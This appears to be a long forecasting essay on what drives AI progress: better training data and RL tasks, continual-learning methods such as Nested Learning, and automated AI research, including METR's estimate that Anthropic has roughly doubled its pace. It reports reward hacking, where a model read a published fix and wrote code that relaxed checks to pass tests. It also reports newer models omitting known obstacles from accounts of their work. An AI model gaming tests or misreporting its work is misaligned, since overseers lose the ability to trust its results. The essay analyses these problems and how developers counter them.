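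Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress, agrees that data have played an important part. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems far too much for the changes in architecture to explain. Ho also notes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training computation. Better data explain that more easily than methods whose advantage depends on scale. He is not fully convinced, because some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and distillation and still found very fast progress.

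### Why data and algorithms can be counted twice

In the earlier example, effective compute grew twelvefold, with a factor of four from chips and three from algorithms. Suppose better data produced a factor of two within that three. A forecaster who kept the full factor of three for algorithms and multiplied by another two for data would count the data twice and get 24 instead of 12. This mistake is easy to make because the usual estimates of algorithmic progress include everything other than computing power.

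Multiplying separately measured gains can also overstate their combined effect. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, multiplying the gain from data by the gain from recipes gives a factor of about 44, but the measured gain from using the 2025 text and the 2025 recipe together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Each improvement raised benchmark scores by about the same amount with or without the other. But the same rise in score can correspond to different amounts of computation at different points on the curve, so the two efficiency gains need not multiply.

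Some gains attributed to data actually come from computing power. Ho points out that when a large model writes the training material for a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's training computation. The small model looks remarkably efficient because the large model's computation is left out. RL has a similar problem. Xiaomi spent 43.8% of its larger model's RL budget on generating attempts. If a new data center lets a developer generate ten times as many attempts, an observer could count this as a release of both computing power and data, even though only the number of chips has changed. There are two separate releases only if the developer also has new tasks or better graders.

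### A finite stock of text and a growing supply of tasks

The twelvefold gain from better text is unlikely to happen again in the same way. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Selection has a limit because a developer that filters too strictly has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which can work less well than using a larger, slightly worse dataset.

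The supply of RL tasks isn't fixed in this way. Xiaomi can use AI systems to turn features of existing programs into new tasks, even when nobody has reported a bug. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, now works mostly on RL. Millidge finds it plausible that spending on data has been growing three- to fourfold a year.

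This steady growth would become a release only if tasks suddenly became much cheaper to make or if a new kind of grader made training possible in a large field. Ho raises the possibility that AI systems could cause very rapid progress just by building better environments. A reader commenting on his essay at Epoch AI argues that by the time AI can do AI research, developers will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of knowledge work, leaving little easy progress from data. The disagreement is mainly about how fast the returns to more environments diminish, which none of the studies above measured across many fields.

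Cunningham and colleagues include a shortage of good data among the things that could slow AI progress. They also cite the counterargument that data will not become the limit, because most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

### What could go wrong

Models can earn rewards without learning the intended skill. Xiaomi asked its model to repair an old version of pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The model installed a newer version and read the published fix. In response, Xiaomi deleted leftover files, removed later code history and restricted network access. It then had another AI agent search for ways to cheat, and blocked them until the agent found no more. During the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. That could still mean up to 500 attempts in each batch, not counting any undetected cheating.

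Models can also pass the tests with bad work. When Xiaomi graded only on test results, its models increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed checks. Adding a second grader that compared the quality of passing solutions reduced this behavior, and grading took 12.7% of the larger model's RL budget. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* also describes using AI monitoring tools to find problems during large-scale RL. Better models may be better at finding such loopholes, so grading them well could take more resources.

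If developers repeatedly train models on unchecked synthetic data from earlier models, errors can build up and rare material can disappear. Tests reduce this danger for computer programs by bringing in information from outside the model, but ordinary prose has no comparable test. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment did not include synthetic data, and an important open question is whether such data can enlarge a body of text without making models worse.

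Good tasks are expensive to write by hand. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on models that operate computer screens, explains that a task's instructions, starting state and grader must all agree. It automates the work and requires each grader to reject the untouched starting state and accept a correct final one. It also adds a separate testing stage, because a grader can pass both checks and still reward the wrong thing. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and its competitor Surge AI at around $1 billion each. He doubts that paying experts to cover every human skill would suddenly lead to superintelligence, and the need for so much expert work moved him slightly toward expecting human-level AI later.

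Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about their plans for AI that learns continually, he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake." They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it knows through real experience.

The objection is weaker for program repair, where the model works on real code and the tests actually run. It applies more directly to Xiaomi's office tasks, in which AI agents build local imitations of business software and fill them with invented records. A model can master the imitation and still fail when a customer changes a request or the real software behaves differently. Developers can update their simulations as they find such failures, but their progress then depends on how quickly they can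 gather real-world experience.

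## New architectures and continual learning

Sutton and Javed want AI systems that keep learning from real experience, which current language models can't do. Before releasing a model, a developer freezes its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. After that, a user's corrections don't change the weights, even if the user corrects the same mistake every day for a year.

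If a model could keep learning after release, each copy would improve at its own job, and the developer might be able to combine what the copies learned. That gain is hard to convert into effective compute, because no amount of training before release can teach a model the unwritten habits of a particular office.

A model can use new information while it is in the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Researchers call this in-context learning. Once the information leaves the window, the model loses it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

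### Why further training erases old skills

Further training, the obvious way to teach a model new things, often destroys what it already knows. Researchers first saw this catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still happens in large language models, and that there is some evidence that larger ones forget more.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and both equal 1. An old skill works when *a* + *b* = 2, and a new skill works when *a* = 3. Training on the new skill alone moves *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the old skill is lost. The model could have had both skills with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, but the new examples contained no information about the old skill, so training on them did not lower *b*.

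In a real model each weight contributes to many skills, so this happens constantly. Developers avoid it by retraining on the old and new material together, which is slow and expensive.

### The main remedies

Replay is a version of full retraining that uses less compute by mixing only a sample of old examples into the new ones. In the two-weight model, training on both conditions gives *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which preserves both skills. However, the developer has to keep examples of everything the model should retain, and the model can lose any skill missing from the sample.

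Another approach limits how far important weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

total error = new-task error + (λ/2) Σ *F<sub>i</sub>* (*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *θ<sub>i</sub>*\*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>*\* is a weight's old value, *θ<sub>i</sub>* is its new value, *F<sub>i</sub>* measures how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the penalty counts as much as the new task in the two-weight model, *a* stops at 2 and *b* stays at 1, which leaves both skills partly wrong. The method measures each weight's importance separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering *b* would make up for raising *a*.

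Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. It works well for small updates but can't hold large new skills.

External memory leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system saves notes or past conversations in a database and later puts the relevant ones into the context window. New information doesn't overwrite old, but the system has to find the right note at the right time, and old and new notes have to share limited space. Some models can read up to 2 million tokens at once, which is enough for only 13 to 18 of the long program-repair attempts on which Xiaomi trains its models.

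In-context learning does seem to generalize better than weight changes when there are only a few examples, according to evidence cited in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for AI agents with several kinds of memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to such cases because it needs many attempts at each task, while a deployed agent usually meets a situation once and can't reset the world to try again. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to learn under this restriction.

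### Nested Learning and Hope

The remaining approach gives different parts of a network different learning speeds. In a standard Transformer, the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, respond to every new token, but the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's lasting knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted a range of speeds between these extremes, as in the human brain.

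They replaced each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. Each block accumulates its errors between updates, then corrects its weights in one step. The fast blocks pick up new information quickly but soon overwrite it, while the slow ones keep it longer and may still hold something useful that a fast block has lost. Training also links the blocks' starting weights, so a fast block can recover lost knowledge.

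The prototype, Hope, puts a small memory network in front of this chain. The network adjusts its own learning as it processes input, including the targets it learns from and the size of each update. A variant called Hope-Attention replaces the memory network with ordinary attention.

For one set of tests, the researchers converted two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the number Meta had originally used to train the larger model. The converted models then learned to sort text into categories, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They did better than unconverted models with the same extra training, and better than models that used elastic weight consolidation.

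In a harder test, the models had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context and translate them into English. The ordinary model coped with one language at a time, but when it studied the two one after the other, it lost nearly everything it had gained from the material. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's one-language scores even after studying both.

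The results were much weaker when the researchers trained Hope from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. In one test that hid several facts in 16,000 tokens of text, a standard Transformer scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%. At that length, Hope beat the Transformer only on the easiest of six tests, while Hope-Attention did about as well as the Transformer on most of them. The evidence so far favors adding layers of different speeds to a Transformer over replacing its attention.

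The evidence also comes from small models. Even including Meta's original training, the larger converted Llama took about 1/700 of the computation used for Grok 4. These experiments don't show whether a frontier model could learn this way for months without losing skills that the tests don't cover.

Google researchers have also proposed letting models "sleep." According to *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the model keeps new information in temporary memory while in use. During sleep it stops taking input, adds small new modules, and moves the information into them. It then trains on data it generates. The new modules protect the old weights, but a model that gained modules every night would eventually become expensive to store.

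### How much present systems learn from experience

A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them, so ordinary benchmarks don't measure continual learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem, and compares the results.

The tasks cover software engineering, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, databases, sales forecasts and poker. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers the database's quirks should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through,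 a migration changes the tables, and the agent has to discard some of what it learned.

The normalized gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.2 from a fresh start and 0.4 with experience, when the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%. That is about what the best system achieved:

| Learning method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
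|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
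| Notes that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table mostly supports this, but Mem0, a dedicated memory system, did as well as full history when both used the same model, and the margins of error are several points wide. The systems learned most in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and almost nothing in poker, software engineering and disease studies. They often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback.

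Asawa and colleagues used sequences only tens of problems long and tested no method that changes weights. Their results therefore show how well current workarounds perform, but not whether something like Hope would do better.

A memory system can look useless merely because a test's later tasks are unrelated to its earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning in which parts of earlier solutions are useful later, and measures how much this transfer improves performance. These controlled sequences separated good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly than sequences without guaranteed reuse, where gains were often small and memory sometimes made performance worse. An office worker's tasks probably fall somewhere between the two, so a good score on the controlled sequences may overstate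 the benefit in daily use.

Later tests have led to similar conclusions. In *AhaBench* (September 2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues had agents solve mysteries by questioning a partner, learn calculations from a person, and run a business for a simulated year. They concluded that frontier agents are "not yet continual learners." *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested eleven model variants and called continual learning a key challenge.

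### How hard is the problem?

Predictions about continual learning have differed widely. According to Transformer's article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that its absence was a major obstacle to general intelligence that nobody would overcome within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

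In December 2026, the public evidence is against Douglas. Besides the autumn benchmarks, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported on 2 December that companies still have to guide reasoning models repeatedly, as if they were new employees. The start-up it covers sells a solution and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the description fits the benchmarks. Still, Douglas's wording is vague enough that some people might accept better memory tools as a solution, and a laboratory could have an unpublished method.

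Researchers have made some progress on changing weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received graded answers to practice mathematics problems and edited its own weights. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Ten days after the result was published, nobody had independently repeated it.

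Part of the disagreement is about whether weights need to change at all. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mark Girolami, chief scientist of the start-up in Tech.eu's article, thinks the problem is mainly how companies design and deploy AI systems. His firm's software learns how an organization works and rewrites prompts before they reach an unchanged frontier model. Plain in-context learning did well on Continual Learning Bench, which gives this view some support. But Claude Opus 4.7, the larger and more expensive model, gained no more from experience than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there is reason to doubt that scale alone will be enough.

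Sutton and Javed believe that the weights do have to change, and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue their approach. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks that language models are about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the pair's continual backprop algorithm. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units in a network. It is best known for helping with a related problem, in which a network loses the ability to learn anything new after long training. A network that can still learn new things may still forget old ones, so Sutton's claim about forgetting needs to be tested separately.

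Some companies already sell a slower form of continual learning. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, automatically retrains an open model using feedback from a customer's applications, according to Inc. Russia. If retraining becomes a little cheaper and more frequent each year, continual learning could arrive so gradually that it never causes a visible jump.

Safety concerns could slow continual learning further. Users can't talk a model with frozen weights into permanent bad behavior, and a developer can test it once before release, whereas a model that changes every day needs daily testing. The self-editing researchers want a person to approve every modified model, and Trajectory's founders also insist on human control.

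### Would a new method find enough hardware waiting?

The release could be much more sudden if the missing piece is a new learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes defends an older scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power.

Byrnes believes the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because its description has to fit in the human genome, yet brains of this one design invented farming, science and computers. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human text and will struggle to go far beyond it, so someone will have to find a different algorithm. He guesses that it could run at human level and speed on about one gaming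 chip, and that the same chip might be enough to train it.

If he is right, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 have the untapped capacity to run at least 20 million such AIs, because an H100 is considerably more powerful than a gaming chip. Some 100,000 neuroscience papers would be a second untapped input, since developers could quickly use their details once they understood the main idea.

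Not everyone accepts the first step, because the cortex may be less uniform than it assumes and much of human ability may come from other parts of the brain. Several newer architectures, including RWKV and Mamba, have roughly matched the Transformer without clearly surpassing it. This could mean that scale matters more than architecture, or equally that all these architectures share a limitation that a different approach would remove. Byrnes concedes that people rarely discover a hugely profitable technology many years after it first became possible.

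A new method would also have to suit existing chips. AI chips are fastest when they process many tokens at once with the same weights, and the Transformer overtook the LSTM partly because it can do this during training. An algorithm that changed the weights after every token would have to process text one token at a time. Behrouz and colleagues avoid this by updating the weights once per chunk of tokens, so the network can process all the tokens in a chunk together.

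Serving customers would also be difficult if each needed a separately trained copy of the model. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 100 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, so copies for 1,000 customers would need 100 terabytes. If each customer instead had only a LoRA addition a thousandth the size of the model, all 1,000 additions would fit in another 100 gigabytes. A method that changes a few weights per customer could therefore make good use of existing data centers, while one that changes all of them would be limited by the shortage of memory chips.

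How long the tuning would take depends mostly on how large each experiment has to be. One rough estimate puts the computation of a human lifetime at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could complete a run of that size in about 23 minutes, or more than 20,000 a year. If runs of that size were enough, developers could try thousands of variations within months of the discovery. If the method only worked in runs as large as Grok 4's, the same chips could complete about 14 a year. Developers would then need years to try even a few dozen variations, and outsiders would probably notice the improvement along the way.

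Long tests, as well as limited computing power, could slow the tuning. Developers have to show that a continual learner still works after weeks or months of use, and they can shorten such a test only by simulating the experience. Sutton and Javed's own objection to simulators applies here. If the system has to learn from real customers or physical machines, more chips won't shorten a three-month trial.

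A method that works on existing models could come into use much sooner. The Llama conversion needed a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, so a developer with a proven technique could add it to a finished model without waiting for a new data center. The first sign would probably be a sharp rise in scores on tests like Continual Learning Bench. The ECI might hardly move at first, since its benchmarks consist mostly of separate tasks, where a model can't benefit from what it learned on earlier tasks.

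## Automated AI research

A developer could get any of these improvements sooner if AI systems did more of the research. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layers that learn at different speeds would help a frontier model. She picks a version to test, writes the code, trains some small models, compares their scores, and decides whether the idea deserves a larger trial. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now do much of the coding and testing, but people still make most of the decisions.

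Automated research differs from the other three inputs because it can help release them. Automated researchers could build training environments, look for a method of continual learning, or write software that gets more work out of each chip. They could also improve the models that do the next round of research.

### Which steps agents can do

Epoch AI sorts AI research and development into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analyzing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses its own agents, applies this scheme to the work its researchers delegate. In November OpenAI added estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

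| Kind of work | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Build | Environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Build | Code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |
| Run | Launching training runs | 35% |
| Run | Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Analyze | Analytical tasks in general | 58% |
| Communicate | Communication tasks in general | 69% |

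Three of these figures come from the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The others come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Researchers rarely let agents decide what to study. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Even at the higher success rates, people still have a lot to do. If a project needs one piece of infrastructure, one launch, one monitored run and one analysis, and success at each is independent, an agent will complete all four alone about 7% of the time.

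But agents are improving quickly. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this increase may not be real improvement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In its September analysis, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and agents may well do worst on those.

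People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September flagship, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

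An outside test of open-ended research found a similar divide. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since July, but the test suggests that agents can complete every technical step and still not produce research an expert would accept.

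In September OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's own success rates only loosely support this claim. Agents still fail to complete most four- to eight-hour tasks alone, and in the six months before the claim, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of that length. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

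*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports from the models' safety documentation that OpenAI has also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of the rating. OpenAI's safety framework defines High as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. A system could easily meet that definition without being able to run a research program. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to such an engineer plus a 2024 model. The documentation also says that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which is a fault that matters in an assistant.

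### How much work agents do

OpenAI's use of agents has grown even faster than the agents' success rates. Until June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, when daily use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000.

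Spending and running time are poor measures of progress, since an agent's eight hours on a useless experiment count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. The amount of code produced has a similar problem. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

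A more modest figure comes from a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization on what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but it made people compare agents with something else they valued.

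According to an index Anthropic published in September, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't show whether Claude speeds up research, because people might spend as long checking its work as they once spent doing it themselves.

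### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, the organization that measures time horizons, looked at speed directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. This took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staffing and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

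Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the old one must have been about 15. At the new rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

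The chart includes models that the public has never used. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without them, one could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and little other change in the rate of progress.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyzes the scores. Reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look too slow by comparison.

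METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's training compute may have grown all along, but steady growth would already be part of the earlier trend. METR could check this against Anthropic's compute records for each area of training, which outsiders can only guess at. The finding weakens Benjamin Todd's earlier suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might reflect one unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

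If METR is right about compute, everything else must have sped up by more than a factor of two. In the earlier example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, with a factor of four from chips and three from algorithms. Doubling that pace means twelvefold growth every six months, or 144-fold a year. Chips still contribute only a factor of four, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 36. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than three times the old rate of algorithmic progress. The example treats points on the index as proportional to orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is only roughly true.

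### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone had raised it by a factor of about 1.8. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those who used its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that for Claude Mythos 5.

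There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's previous research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

But the employees could be right about their own tasks even if research as a whole isn't going 12 times as fast. Suppose agents make 55% of the work 12 times as fast but don't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. A 100-day project would then take about 50 days. Even if agents did their part instantly, it would still take 45. So improving agents at tasks they already do well may add little, which is why the steps at which they fail matter so much.

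METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

### Other explanations

The late-2025 change might have less to do with agents than METR thinks. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that when the ECI frontier's growth rate doubled in 2024, as reasoning models appeared, the change came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The agents of 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's doubling, so perhaps Anthropic's also came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI.

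This explanation fits several of METR's findings. METR says it may have overstated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. Its estimate is also lower when it includes all developers' models, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. If the explanation is right, the release of RL caused most of the speed-up, and also attributing it to automated research would be double-counting.

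It is harder to reconcile with the most recent data. METR believes that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, and it found evidence that some growth rates have risen further. dprkay suggests a compromise, with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by improvement at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. That also fits METR's chart quite well, but the chart includes too few models to settle the matter.

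OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but its rate of progress has not yet doubled. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and the two figures may not be fully comparable. Agents could still have a large effect, because OpenAI's staff used them much less until the summer of 2026, and better research can take months to produce a better model.

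Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a broader case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He stressed that AI systems complete only short tasks on their own, and he read their results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures count against that reading, at least for the tasks that researchers delegate. But his doubt about task length is still reasonable, because even an eight-hour task is much smaller than a project that takes a team several months.

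The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasize diminishing returns. Suppose the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes one year of research, the second takes two, the third four, and the fourth eight. Researchers would make three gains in seven years. If they worked twice as fast, they would do fourteen years' worth of research in that time, still a year short of the fourth gain. With returns like these, faster research soon brings only a little more progress.

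METR had similarly thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because with diminishing returns and a dependence on growing compute, other inputs would have to increase remarkably. It then found no evidence that shortages of data, computing power or new algorithms would block progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. This is evidence against steep diminishing returns in the near term, but METR's view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this finding.

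### The missing evidence

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say what kind of information was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. It acknowledges that the public must now rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but the cuts protect Anthropic's interests as well as the public's. If he is right, other developers could still copy some of what is speeding up Anthropic's research.

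Anthropic's statements had been more cautious than METR's. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the report's private version was only slightly below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

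Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, likewise found no sustained doubling of pace. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the card estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. A sustained factor of 1.5 to 1.9 would be consistent with the card and well inside METR's range. The disagreement is therefore small, but it matters for any company rule that takes effect at a factor of two.

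### How much remains untapped

Developers have already begun to release this input. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI now gives the company about 24 extra days of progress each month. If the pace is only 1.4 times what it was, which is the lower estimate, and AI's share is the same, the gain is about ten days. Either would be a large change in the rate of progress, although forecasters who already count on AI's help would have expected part of it.

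Much of the potential of current models remains unused. An OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile uses nearly ten times as much agent time by value as the median researcher. Some of the gap must reflect different kinds of work, but some may close as people learn to manage many agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at once, but only a little over a tenth had run sixteen. Smaller developers could also gain by adopting the same methods.

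The largest untapped part is the work people still do themselves, especially choosing questions and judging results. Better models would have to take over these steps before research could continue for weeks without human decisions. One OpenAI pretraining researcher thought they still chose ideas better than AI, but was not at all confident this would last. A model that learned from experience might help, since research taste seems to come partly from seeing which earlier ideas worked.

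Computing power is another obstacle, because agents need chips to run on and more chips for the experiments they propose. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra AI labor doubled the pace of progress, that would rule out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but compute could still become a limit later. Algorithms that depend on scale may also have to wait for larger training runs. He now considers it more likely, but far from certain, that AI progress will keep accelerating once research is fully automated.

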